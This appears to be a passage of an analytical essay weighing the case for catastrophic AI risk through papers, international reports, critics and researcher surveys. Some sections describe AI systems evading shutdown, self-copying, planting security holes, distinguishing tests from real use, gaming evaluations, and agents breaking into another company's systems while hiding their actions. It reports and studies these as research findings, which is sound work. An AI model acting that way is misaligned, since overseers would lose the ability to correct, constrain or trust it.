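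### The argument step by step

The argument starts with trends in computing. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective a year, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient a year. Together, these rates increase the effective computation used in the largest training runs about tenfold each year. Technology companies also had enough cash to make their latest runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. If spending kept tripling, a 100-fold increase would take a little over four years and a 1,000-fold increase a little over six, so lack of money alone would not have ended the trend before about 2028. This step of the argument is based on data, though the trends may not continue.

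Bengio and colleagues then argued that there is "no fundamental reason" for progress to stop at human-level abilities. They pointed out that AI already beat people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and that software works faster than people do and runs in millions of copies. Games and protein folding are narrow tasks, so success at them shows that human ability is not a limit in principle, but not that general systems will surpass it soon. Bengio and colleagues asked readers only to take seriously the possibility that such systems will arrive within "the current decade or the next", or by 2039.

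The third step is about autonomy. AI systems in 2023 had little of it, but developers had quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and use other AI models as tools. Companies were openly working on systems that pursue goals and act in the world.

Someone could give such a system harmful goals on purpose. Well-meaning developers could also do it by accident, through a training reward that misses part of what they want, as in the racing game. Training data never covers every situation, so a system can behave well in training and then pursue the wrong thing in a new one. Researchers had seen both faults in existing systems, but it is an inference that the faults will persist in much more capable ones. Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power does not fix them and that they are unlikely to disappear as systems improve.

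The paper's discussion of whether people could stop such a system is almost entirely inference. Its one historical example is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which people have struggled to contain for decades. Bengio and colleagues wrote that a capable system might protect and advance its goals by winning people's trust, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers, copying itself across the world's servers, or planting security holes in the code it helps to write and using them later. They acknowledged that some of the relevant failures, such as an AI system exploiting weaknesses in its shutdown mechanism, had so far appeared only in theory or in laboratory experiments.

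The paper then describes a second route to loss of control, which doesn't require AI systems to scheme. If they become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to use them widely and cut back on expensive human checking, or lose to rivals who do. People would then hand over control gradually. Someone who finds the idea of scheming machines absurd can still accept this economic argument.

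Bengio and colleagues wrote that cybercrime, manipulation and other harms could escalate rapidly and could end in a large-scale loss of life and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". This last step is the least supported part of their argument, and they gave no mechanism by which everyone would die.

### What Bengio and colleagues asked for

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in Science in 2024, calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. If safety's share of budgets is similar, meeting the demand would require at least a tenfold increase. The paper's research agenda includes understanding how models work inside, testing them for dangerous abilities, and reducing bias. It warns that tests can reveal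 a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model may behave differently in a slightly changed setting.

Their demands on governments were designed to suit people who disagree about how fast AI will progress. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and would relax if progress slowed. Regulators would protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and give outside auditors access to a model from the start of its development. Developers, like aircraft makers today, would have to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Governments should be ready to require licences for exceptionally capable systems or halt their development. Russell, another co-author, complained in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) that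 sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies did.

Few of these demands depend on the claim that AI could cause human extinction. A government worried only about AI-enabled hacking would still have reason to want auditors and incident reports. The co-authors refused to rank present harms below future ones and wrote that the two often share mechanisms and solutions.

### The international report in three editions

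The second major statement, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came from a larger and more mixed group. Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Bengio chaired it. The interim edition appeared in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Britain provided the secretariat and agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

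The report is not fully independent evidence for the argument in Science, because six of that paper's 25 co-authors contributed to the report, including Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead. But the contributors also included people who doubted the argument. One senior adviser, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, would soon write the best-known case against it.

The interim edition sorted risks by how they arise. Malicious use covered fake content, disinformation, hacking and dangerous science. Malfunctions covered faulty products, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks covered jobs, the gap between rich and poor countries, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Loss of control was one of thirteen risks and took up about three of the chapter's 27 pages.

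The experts reported that researchers debated how likely loss of control was, but did not vote on the question themselves. They traced the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work. Two researchers who agree on every technical point could therefore give very different probabilities if only one of them expects governments to act in time.

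The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January and spelled out the conditions for loss of control. An AI system would need abilities that let it undermine human control, and it would have to use them, either because someone designed it to or because a technical fault caused unintended behaviour. The report described the necessary abilities as "significantly surpassing those of current systems" and said researchers had seen only "modest advancement" towards them since May. It also said that expert opinion "varies greatly". Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

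In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still concluded, on loss of control, that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". But it reported improvement in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. This weakens the conclusion about current systems at least a little, because the evidence for it comes partly from tests.

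The 2026 edition also treated present harms differently, narrowing its scope to "emerging risks". The heading on malfunctions in its summary covers only reliability and loss of control, whereas bias had its own section in May 2024. On jobs, it replaced some forecasts with early findings, which showed no effect on overall employment but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

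A shift in scientific attention from catastrophe to near-term harms would probably have led to the opposite change. But the narrower scope was an editorial decision about one report, and it doesn't show what researchers in general were working on.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. It is the most developed alternative to the argument in *Science*, partly because they grant that AI may transform society. They also consider electricity and the internet normal technologies. They reject the idea that AI is like a new species that people must contain before it outgrows them.

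Much of their case concerns speed. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the slow process in which people and organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work. Large language models are an invention, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and adds that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A model can improve every few months while hospitals and banks take years to change, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. If they are right, people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

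Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. They argue that however capable a system is, people decide what it may access and can limit it in many ways, including audits, monitoring and the ordinary security measures that already restrict software. A system will have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and one that took its instructions far too literally would fail that test. They therefore regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than restrict who may build powerful models.

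One reply, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is therefore continuous with earlier technologies. This objection is logically fair, but it doesn't address the practical point that slow adoption would give people time to react, whatever kind of thing AI is.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, without any hospital or bank having to adopt them first. Slow adoption offers much less protection against systems that can break into other people's computers than against systems that can do harm only where someone has installed them. The argument that systems must first prove themselves on small tasks has also lost some of its force. If models can distinguish a test from real use, good behaviour in low-stakes settings is weaker evidence of good behaviour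 elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor had foreseen deceptive systems, and treated deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve. They may be right, but then their optimism depends on progress in the same research that Bengio and colleagues said was lagging.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the second route to losing control, the gradual handover to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues assumed that competition would force organisations to stop checking what AI systems do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a larger part of people's jobs. This is an empirical question about workplaces, and the answer probably differs between software companies and operating theatres.

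### The review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticised the literature itself. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research for papers linking AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates, and discarded papers that mentioned the subject only in passing or failed their other criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers to find out how the writers defined AI, how they judged timing and probability, and what they assumed about the economic and political conditions in which AI develops.

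Bareis and colleagues were critical of the papers they reviewed. Many treated machines as rivals of humans, and a considerable proportion defined dangerous AI by properties such as consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire them. Exact probabilities were common and poorly supported. One paper put the chance of developing artificial general intelligence within a few years at 5%, and another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, energy, ownership or regulation. Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to priorities for policymakers.

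The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, all of which are concerned about the risk, acknowledged in *Solving the Right Problem* that the field "lacks a consolidated overview" of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The field has nonetheless asked governments to act on the danger.

But these criticisms only partly apply to the argument Bengio and colleagues made in Science. Their argument does not depend on machine consciousness, because a system can pursue a goal as a chess program pursues checkmate, whether or not it feels anything. They also gave no probability of extinction, and they discussed investment, company cash reserves and the price of chips, the sort of material conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing elsewhere. The complaint about politics is fair, because they wrote little about who owns the technology and what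 the owners want from it.

Bareis and colleagues did not use "loss of control" as a search term, and their definition of the literature excluded preprints and company reports, where much technical work on alignment appears. They acknowledged that their databases did not cover every publication or every scientific view, and they suspected that critics of existential risk mostly published elsewhere. The review is good evidence that a body of peer-reviewed writing was weak in 2024, but because it examined only papers, it is poor evidence about what AI systems do.

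The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in their sample, argued that hardware was improving more slowly, research was producing less for the same effort, and physical limits would eventually stop any process of self-improvement. AI capabilities have continued to grow fast since then, so these bottlenecks have not yet stopped progress. But Thorstad was mainly disputing the idea that growth would continue until machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice, and nobody has observed growth like that.

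### Whether losing control would mean extinction

Some critics accept that AI could be dangerous but doubt that it could cause human extinction. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* examines nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change as ways AI might kill everyone, and finds each very hard to carry out, though not impossible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, scattered around the world. An AI system intent on extinction would have to find the survivors while keeping its own power stations running without human help.

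The objection is strong against confident predictions of extinction, and the argument in Science includes no good answer to it. It is weaker against existential risk as a whole, which would also include 800,000 people surviving under the permanent control of machines. In September 2026, Marcus made a narrower objection about the timing. He thought Coxon could testify to what people inside the companies believed, but he considered some of Coxon's claims speculative and saw no need for anyone to worry about humanity disappearing within five years.

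Others reject the premise of superintelligence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* notes that its possibility is "far from a consensus view" and that it is hard to define because there are many forms of intelligence. This counts against anyone who treats superintelligence as certain, but the argument in Science depends only on systems that outperform people in some important areas, such as hacking and persuasion. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry does repeat the idea, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing cited when he wrote about machines taking control.

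Nature has published sceptical views of warnings about AI catastrophe more than once. Its April 2026 feature cited a survey in which 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, although Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. An earlier Nature editorial had dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper written in reply, argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be low when the possible loss is enormous and leading scientists are among those worried, and that Nature had assembled no comparable expertise on the other side. A low bar justifies investigating a risk, but it doesn't establish that the risk is likely or which policy would reduce it.

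### The premises by December 2026

| Premise of 2023 | Basis at the time | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep advancing fast | Data, extended into the future | Borne out |
| Companies will build systems that act on their own | Early experiments with GPT-4 | Borne out |
| Trained systems will pursue unintended goals | Known cases and theory | Borne out, with a dispute over the cause |
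| Models may behave differently under evaluation | Theory and laboratory work | Borne out |
| Competition will make people hand over critical roles | Economic reasoning | Not borne out on a large scale |
| People will be unable to regain control | Inference | Untested for more capable systems |
| The result could be extinction | Inference | Untested |

The third row depends mostly on how one interprets the Hugging Face break-in. In September the United Nations published an assessment of it by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts with Bengio as co-chair. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that three conditions researchers had long warned about were present together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel gave two explanations. The obvious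 one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

LeCun thought the agents had done what their developers asked. If he is right, they entered another company's computers by following their task too literally, which their developers presumably did not want. That is an example of the reward problem that Bengio and colleagues described, so the case supports the 2023 argument more than LeCun allows. His interpretation does count against the further claim that the agents had acquired goals unrelated to their task.

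There is little evidence on how far people have handed critical roles to AI. The employment findings of February 2026 suggest that AI had not replaced workers on a large scale by then, but they don't measure how many AI decisions people have stopped checking.

People stopped the break-in and regained control, so no AI system has yet shown that it can withstand a determined effort to shut it down. The panel did not take this as assurance about more capable agents, but it also declined to predict a severe loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the abilities that would still have to improve: long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. Agents have now shown some of these abilities in a limited form.

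The panel and the 2026 international report define loss of control differently, which complicates the comparison. The panel defined it as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The international report's definition is much stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that slips out of its test environment for a few days might meet the panel's definition but not the international report's. The international report's judgement that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities also dates from February, five months before the break-in, and was still in circulation when Coxon resigned.

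## The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The open letters did not show whether most AI researchers shared the views of Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories. In October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 20,000 researchers and asked what they expected. Its leader, Katja Grace, had run nearly the same survey on a smaller scale in 2016 and 2022. The 2023 results made headlines as a preprint in January 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

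### Who answered

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and about 1,600 invitations bounced. Of the people the invitation reached, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those respondents continued to the last page.

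The team first tried the survey, which took about 16 minutes, on two random groups of about 1,000 researchers and offered $50 to the members of only one group. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so it gave people who worry about extinction, or who are tired of hearing about it, little reason to take part or decline.

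Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and several questions had more than one wording, assigned at random. This makes the groups comparable, so if two large groups give clearly different answers, the wording is the likely reason. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and put the anonymised answers online, and AI Impacts released new analysis code in December 2024. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the work.

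### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Every respondent got a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, they divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

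Nearly all respondents also received one of three direct questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording. The first was how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year time limit to the first.

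| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: HLMI turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct: AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Direct: inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Direct: AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The paper describes the last column inconsistently. For the direct questions, the main text gives the threshold as "greater than 10%", while a figure in the appendix gives it as 10% or higher. The appendix figure must be right, because if 51% of respondents had answered above 10% on the second direct question, its median would also have been above 10%.

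The answers are not entirely consistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet it got the higher median. The discrepancy is smaller than it looks. People answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump from one round number to the next, and here it doubled with only four more respondents in every hundred answering 10% or more. The result of the general question is odder. An extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction or disempowerment, especially once HLMI is assumed, but its mean was only 9%. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowered the figure.

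### What the 5% means

An invented example shows how the median can be 5% when the mean is 16%. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers, 144%, divided by nine, which is 16%. If the highest answer were 98% instead of 80%, the mean would rise to 18%, but the median would still be 5%.

The median describes a typical researcher. The mean also reflects how worried the most worried researchers are, and someone who trusted all nine equally and needed a single probability for planning would have some reason to prefer it. But a few high answers can raise the mean a lot. In the example, the answer of 80% contributes more to the mean than the other eight combined.

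Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the headlines of January 2024 were variations on one theme, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. IFLScience reported 5% as the mean answer to two of the direct questions, but the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. It is a worse mistake to say that 5% of AI researchers expect extinction. On each of the four questions, at least half of the respondents put the chance at 5% *or more*. The median doesn't show how many of them think extinction is likely. In the example above, only one person in nine does, and the median would still be 5% if nobody did.

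Someone who gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome still thinks humanity will very probably be fine. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The word "extinction" in the headlines is also too narrow, and the figure is best read as an estimate of existential risk. A future in which everyone survives but machines rule permanently would count under the direct questions. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She suspects the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other disasters.

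### The same people worried about deepfakes

About half of the respondents, 1,345 people, also rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, and 86% said it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

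The other six scenarios were:

- bias in AI systems that makes unjust situations worse
- a powerful AI system with badly set goals that causes a catastrophe
- people spending time with AI systems and less with each other
- automation that leaves most people economically powerless (47%)
- AI systems with the wrong goals that become powerful and reduce the human role in decisions
- automation that leaves people struggling to find meaning in their lives

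More than 30% of respondents thought even the least worrying of the eleven deserved substantial or extreme concern.

When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by "extreme" concern alone, the catastrophe from badly set goals came seventh, just behind bias. A scenario can rank high because it is disastrous or because it is almost certain to happen, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers can't separate the two. Deepfakes, for example, already existed in 2023, so it is unsurprising that they ranked above something most respondents thought unlikely. The ranking therefore doesn't show that researchers dismissed loss of control.

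Many of the same people held both worries. On the general question, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 86% of those who rated the scenarios thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Random assignment makes it safe to assume that the people who rated the scenarios were like the rest. If so, at least 44% held both views, because the two figures add up to 144%, and the true overlap is probably larger. In their beliefs, at least, these researchers did not make the choice between near-term harms and existential risk that later commentators described, though they may have done so in how they spent their working time.

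Some answers suggest that it would not all have gone to existential risk. Most respondents (54%) thought the argument that a capable system will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought this problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. Of the 671 respondents asked about other people's fears of AI, 55% attributed those fears largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

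70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research in general more priority than it had, and only 8% said less. They came closer to agreement on this than on anything else in the survey. It was also easy to agree with, because the definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, from explaining how a model reaches its answers to policy work on sharing the benefits. Half of the respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias, which made no measurable difference to their answers.

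### From 2016 to 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Between the second and third rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and thousands of people signed the two public warnings. Researchers brought their forecast for HLMI forward by thirteen years, after moving it by only one year in the previous six. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had reported for the first round. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to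 38%.

The field's most famous members became more alarmed in 2023, but researchers as a whole did not. If anything, fewer researchers gave high estimates as the warnings multiplied. The mean probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, also fell, which suggests that respondents moved towards the middle rather than becoming more optimistic. This happened before Davos 2024 and every other date that commentators have given for the shift in attention, so that shift can't have caused it.

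The sample also changed. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted only a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and in 2023 it added four other venues. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two and found very similar opinions. However, the detailed comparison in their appendix covers forecast dates and includes no estimates of harm. The change of sample may therefore explain part of the fall in the mean, but it gives little reason to doubt the median, which was the same each time.

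One survey from the years between found a median other than 5%. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, along with some of the 2016 respondents. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions the discrepancy without explaining it. Researchers may have been less worried in 2019. It is also possible that 2% and 5% are both small numbers people choose when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out, in which case neither the lower figure in 2019 nor the stable 5% in the other surveys means much.

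Grace and colleagues also cite two surveys that asked different questions. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers in computational linguistics, about 5% of those they were trying to reach. They found that 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe need not be existential, and "plausible" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. Most respondents to the larger survey were also optimists, so this result does not rebut the 5% figure.

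### The criticisms, and Grace's answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 people on the list, but he declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He thought such vague notions obscured more urgent problems.

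Dietterich is right about the general question. But the three direct questions are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and don't assume that HLMI will arrive. Their medians were the same or higher, so that assumption can't have produced the 5%. Grace also replies that half of the respondents had rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any question about extinction. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because respondents could enter a number without giving reasons or having any idea how the disaster would happen. Dietterich doubted that most had done a careful risk analysis, and he is surely right, since they had about 15 minutes for the whole survey.

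Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates but defends them as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey shows that this claim is false. For that purpose, respondents had to answer sincerely, but their forecasts didn't have to be accurate.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES, where researchers who study present harms publish. This criticism is valid. She also said that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she had ignored hers, so the answers would come disproportionately from junior researchers. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, but this made little difference to the result. Among them, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome,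 compared with 58% of all respondents. The share declined mildly with experience, to 48% among people with twenty or more years in their field.

Non-response is the bigger worry. When Grace announced the results on a web forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that many researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk had probably never opened the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, shows the effect self-selection can have. Before the event, the audience's mean answer to a version of the first direct question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The different population and two more years of AI progress account for some of that gap, but people who choose to attend an event about a danger also tend to believe in it.

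Grace's best evidence against a bias of that kind is a subgroup. Some respondents said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk. Their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as everyone's. People who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, either because thinking about the risk makes it look worse or because worried people think about it more. (A table in the paper's appendix has 71% of this second group giving more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. Another table puts the median of those who had thought more at 5%, so the first one must contain an error.)

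Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because they reject the whole subject. In the 2024 round, she gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research. From this she guesses that such objections could account for about 10% of non-respondents, with a small effect on the results.

A rough calculation narrowly supports Grace. If 10% of those who did not respond in 2023 would have answered 0%, they would make up about 8.5% of the people AI Impacts reached. Including them would move the median for the general question to the current 45th percentile, which is still 5% because only 42% of respondents answered lower. If more than about 16% of nonrespondents would have answered 0%, the median would fall below 5%. Two out of twelve is 17%, and a sample of twelve is far too small to distinguish 10% from 17%.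 A typical estimate of a few percent still looks safe, but the claim that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or higher is less certain than Grace allows.

Her argument is stronger when she compares her survey with others. A larger 2024 survey by a team at University College London had a response rate of 4%. Response rates of around 10% are normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

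Another objection concerns funding. Open Philanthropy is one of several backers of AI Impacts that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that people in AI were increasingly reluctant to let the movement set their agenda. Grace answers that funding has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. She says it would be odd to pay $100,000 to reduce bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. Even if a researcher feels no such obligation, funders can influence which questions she thinks are worth asking, which is closer to Dietterich's complaint, though they can't easily influence how 2,778 respondents answer.

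### How far to trust the numbers

Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean something far smaller. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the other participants'. Grace points out that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would presumably type 0% or 1%. She also notes that many respondents gave well over 5%, and it would be strange if they too meant tiny probabilities. Nobody has tried the lightning example on AI researchers, so the objection remains open.

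The forecasts of timing call for more caution, because they varied with the wording of the question. Half of the respondents estimated how likely HLMI was by certain years, and they put the 50% point 34 years away. The other half named the years by which it would reach certain probabilities, and they put the 50% point 17 years away. Other respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two should mean almost the same thing, but the combined forecast for occupations was 2116, nearly seventy years after the 2047 forecast for tasks.

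*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also mentions a pattern from older predictions, in which forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The 2023 forecast of 24 years fits this pattern, but the forecasts of 45 and about 37 years from earlier rounds don't.

Wording affected the answers about extinction much less than this. The median answers to four questions were 5% or 10%, and academics and people in industry had the same median. The median was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. People who had studied in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, so a representative sample might have given slightly higher figures. Agreement among respondents doesn't make the figures accurate forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a record of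 accurate predictions, gave a median well below 1% when Karger and colleagues asked them about extinction from AI. The survey is still much better evidence of what researchers were prepared to say in October 2023 than any open letter.

### The 2024 round and after

The 2023 survey is a baseline taken near the peak of the public warnings, so a later survey is needed to show whether beliefs changed afterwards. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer figures in July, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that her 2024 results "should be out soon". In October she was still saying they would come out.

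By August 2026, AI Impacts had published the results of a later round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. AI Impacts describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since its own 2023 round had about 1,200 more respondents. The subtitle suggests that forecasts for advanced AI have moved earlier again, and it doesn't suggest that researchers became less concerned about safety in 2024. It doesn't show whether the median of 5% changed.

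Opinion on what to do about the risk may have moved further. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed, and 38% wanted it faster. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The rise from 35% to over half is suggestive at most, because the 2023 question concerned the pace of all AI progress rather than slowing or stopping the most advanced systems, and the two groups of researchers may also differ.

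## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them most

In June 2024, a month after Axios declared the doomers beaten, a team at University College London (UCL) began asking AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% put existential risk first. Nature's sceptical feature of April 2026 cited this result, which seems to clash with the 5% median that AI Impacts had found less than a year before the UCL survey. The two figures are compatible because the 5% is the median of the probabilities respondents gave, while the 3% is the share of respondents who named existential risk as their main worry. But the 3% also understates how many researchers were worried about losing control of AI.

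### Who answered

The team collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, an online archive where researchers share papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It then emailed a random 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors. AI Impacts had contacted only people who published at six leading venues, so the UCL sample was broader. It included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 81% were men and a quarter worked in the United States.

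The paper's response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%, which is presumably the source of the 4% that Grace quotes. Unlike AI Impacts, UCL did not pay participants. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are probably overrepresented.

A total of 3,718 respondents wrote in the box. The team sorted the answers by hand after topic-modelling software gave unhelpful results. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51, including one for answers that did not address the question. Each answer could go in up to three categories, so the shares add up to about 137%.

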